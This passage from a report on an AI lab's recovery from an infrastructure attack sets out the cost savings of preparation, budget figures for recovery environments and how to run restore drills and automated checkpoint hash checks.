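The prepared lab's cluster is idle for five days and repeats one day of computing, which costs $4.7 million. Preparation therefore saves 24 days of computing, or $18.9 million. If the new directory had taken the unprepared lab three days instead of ten, preparation would still save 17 days, or $13.4 million.

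Suppose the recovery environment costs $561,000 a year, and the two engineers who maintain it and the other defences cost another $800,000. Counting only computing costs, the preparation pays for itself if the lab expects such an attack more often than about once every 14 years. Nobody knows whether attacks will be that frequent, so on these numbers the case for the full set of defences is good but not overwhelming. The case is much stronger if the lab also counts the effect on its customers, or the chance that the locks fail and it has to retrain the model from scratch.

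Some of the measures are so clearly worthwhile that the calculation is hardly necessary. Locked copies of the manifests and logs save the lab from repeating eight days of training, worth $6.3 million, and cost almost nothing to store.

### Rehearsing the restore

The eight-day timeline assumes that the staff have done all this before. McWhirt and colleagues recommend exercises that restore the most important services from beginning to end, using the isolated backups and the separate communication system, and that measure the recovery time and the recovery point. They warn that recovery plans go out of date because systems change and people leave without anyone updating the plan.

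A useful drill at this lab would begin with a manager picking a checkpoint at random. A team that didn't write the instructions would then have to find it, decrypt it, check its hashes, load it and run the acceptance test without using the main identity system, while somebody times each step. The manager should also make the drill harder, for example by declaring one of the people who hold part of the key unreachable, or by giving the team a week-old registry.

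Four drills a year with ten people for two days each take 80 person-days. That is a lot of time for a small infrastructure team, and a lab may prefer two full drills and some shorter ones that cover only the keys or the directory. McWhirt and colleagues advise signing contracts with recovery specialists and software vendors in advance. The lab should include these outside contacts in its drills, and check that someone answers the emergency number at night.

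The lab can automate part of the testing. On a 10-gigabit line, a clean server can read one full checkpoint in 3.1 hours and recalculate its hashes as it reads. The archive receives one checkpoint a day, so the server can check each new one the night after it arrives. The lab still needs the drills because these checks detect damaged files but not missing people or forgotten passwords.
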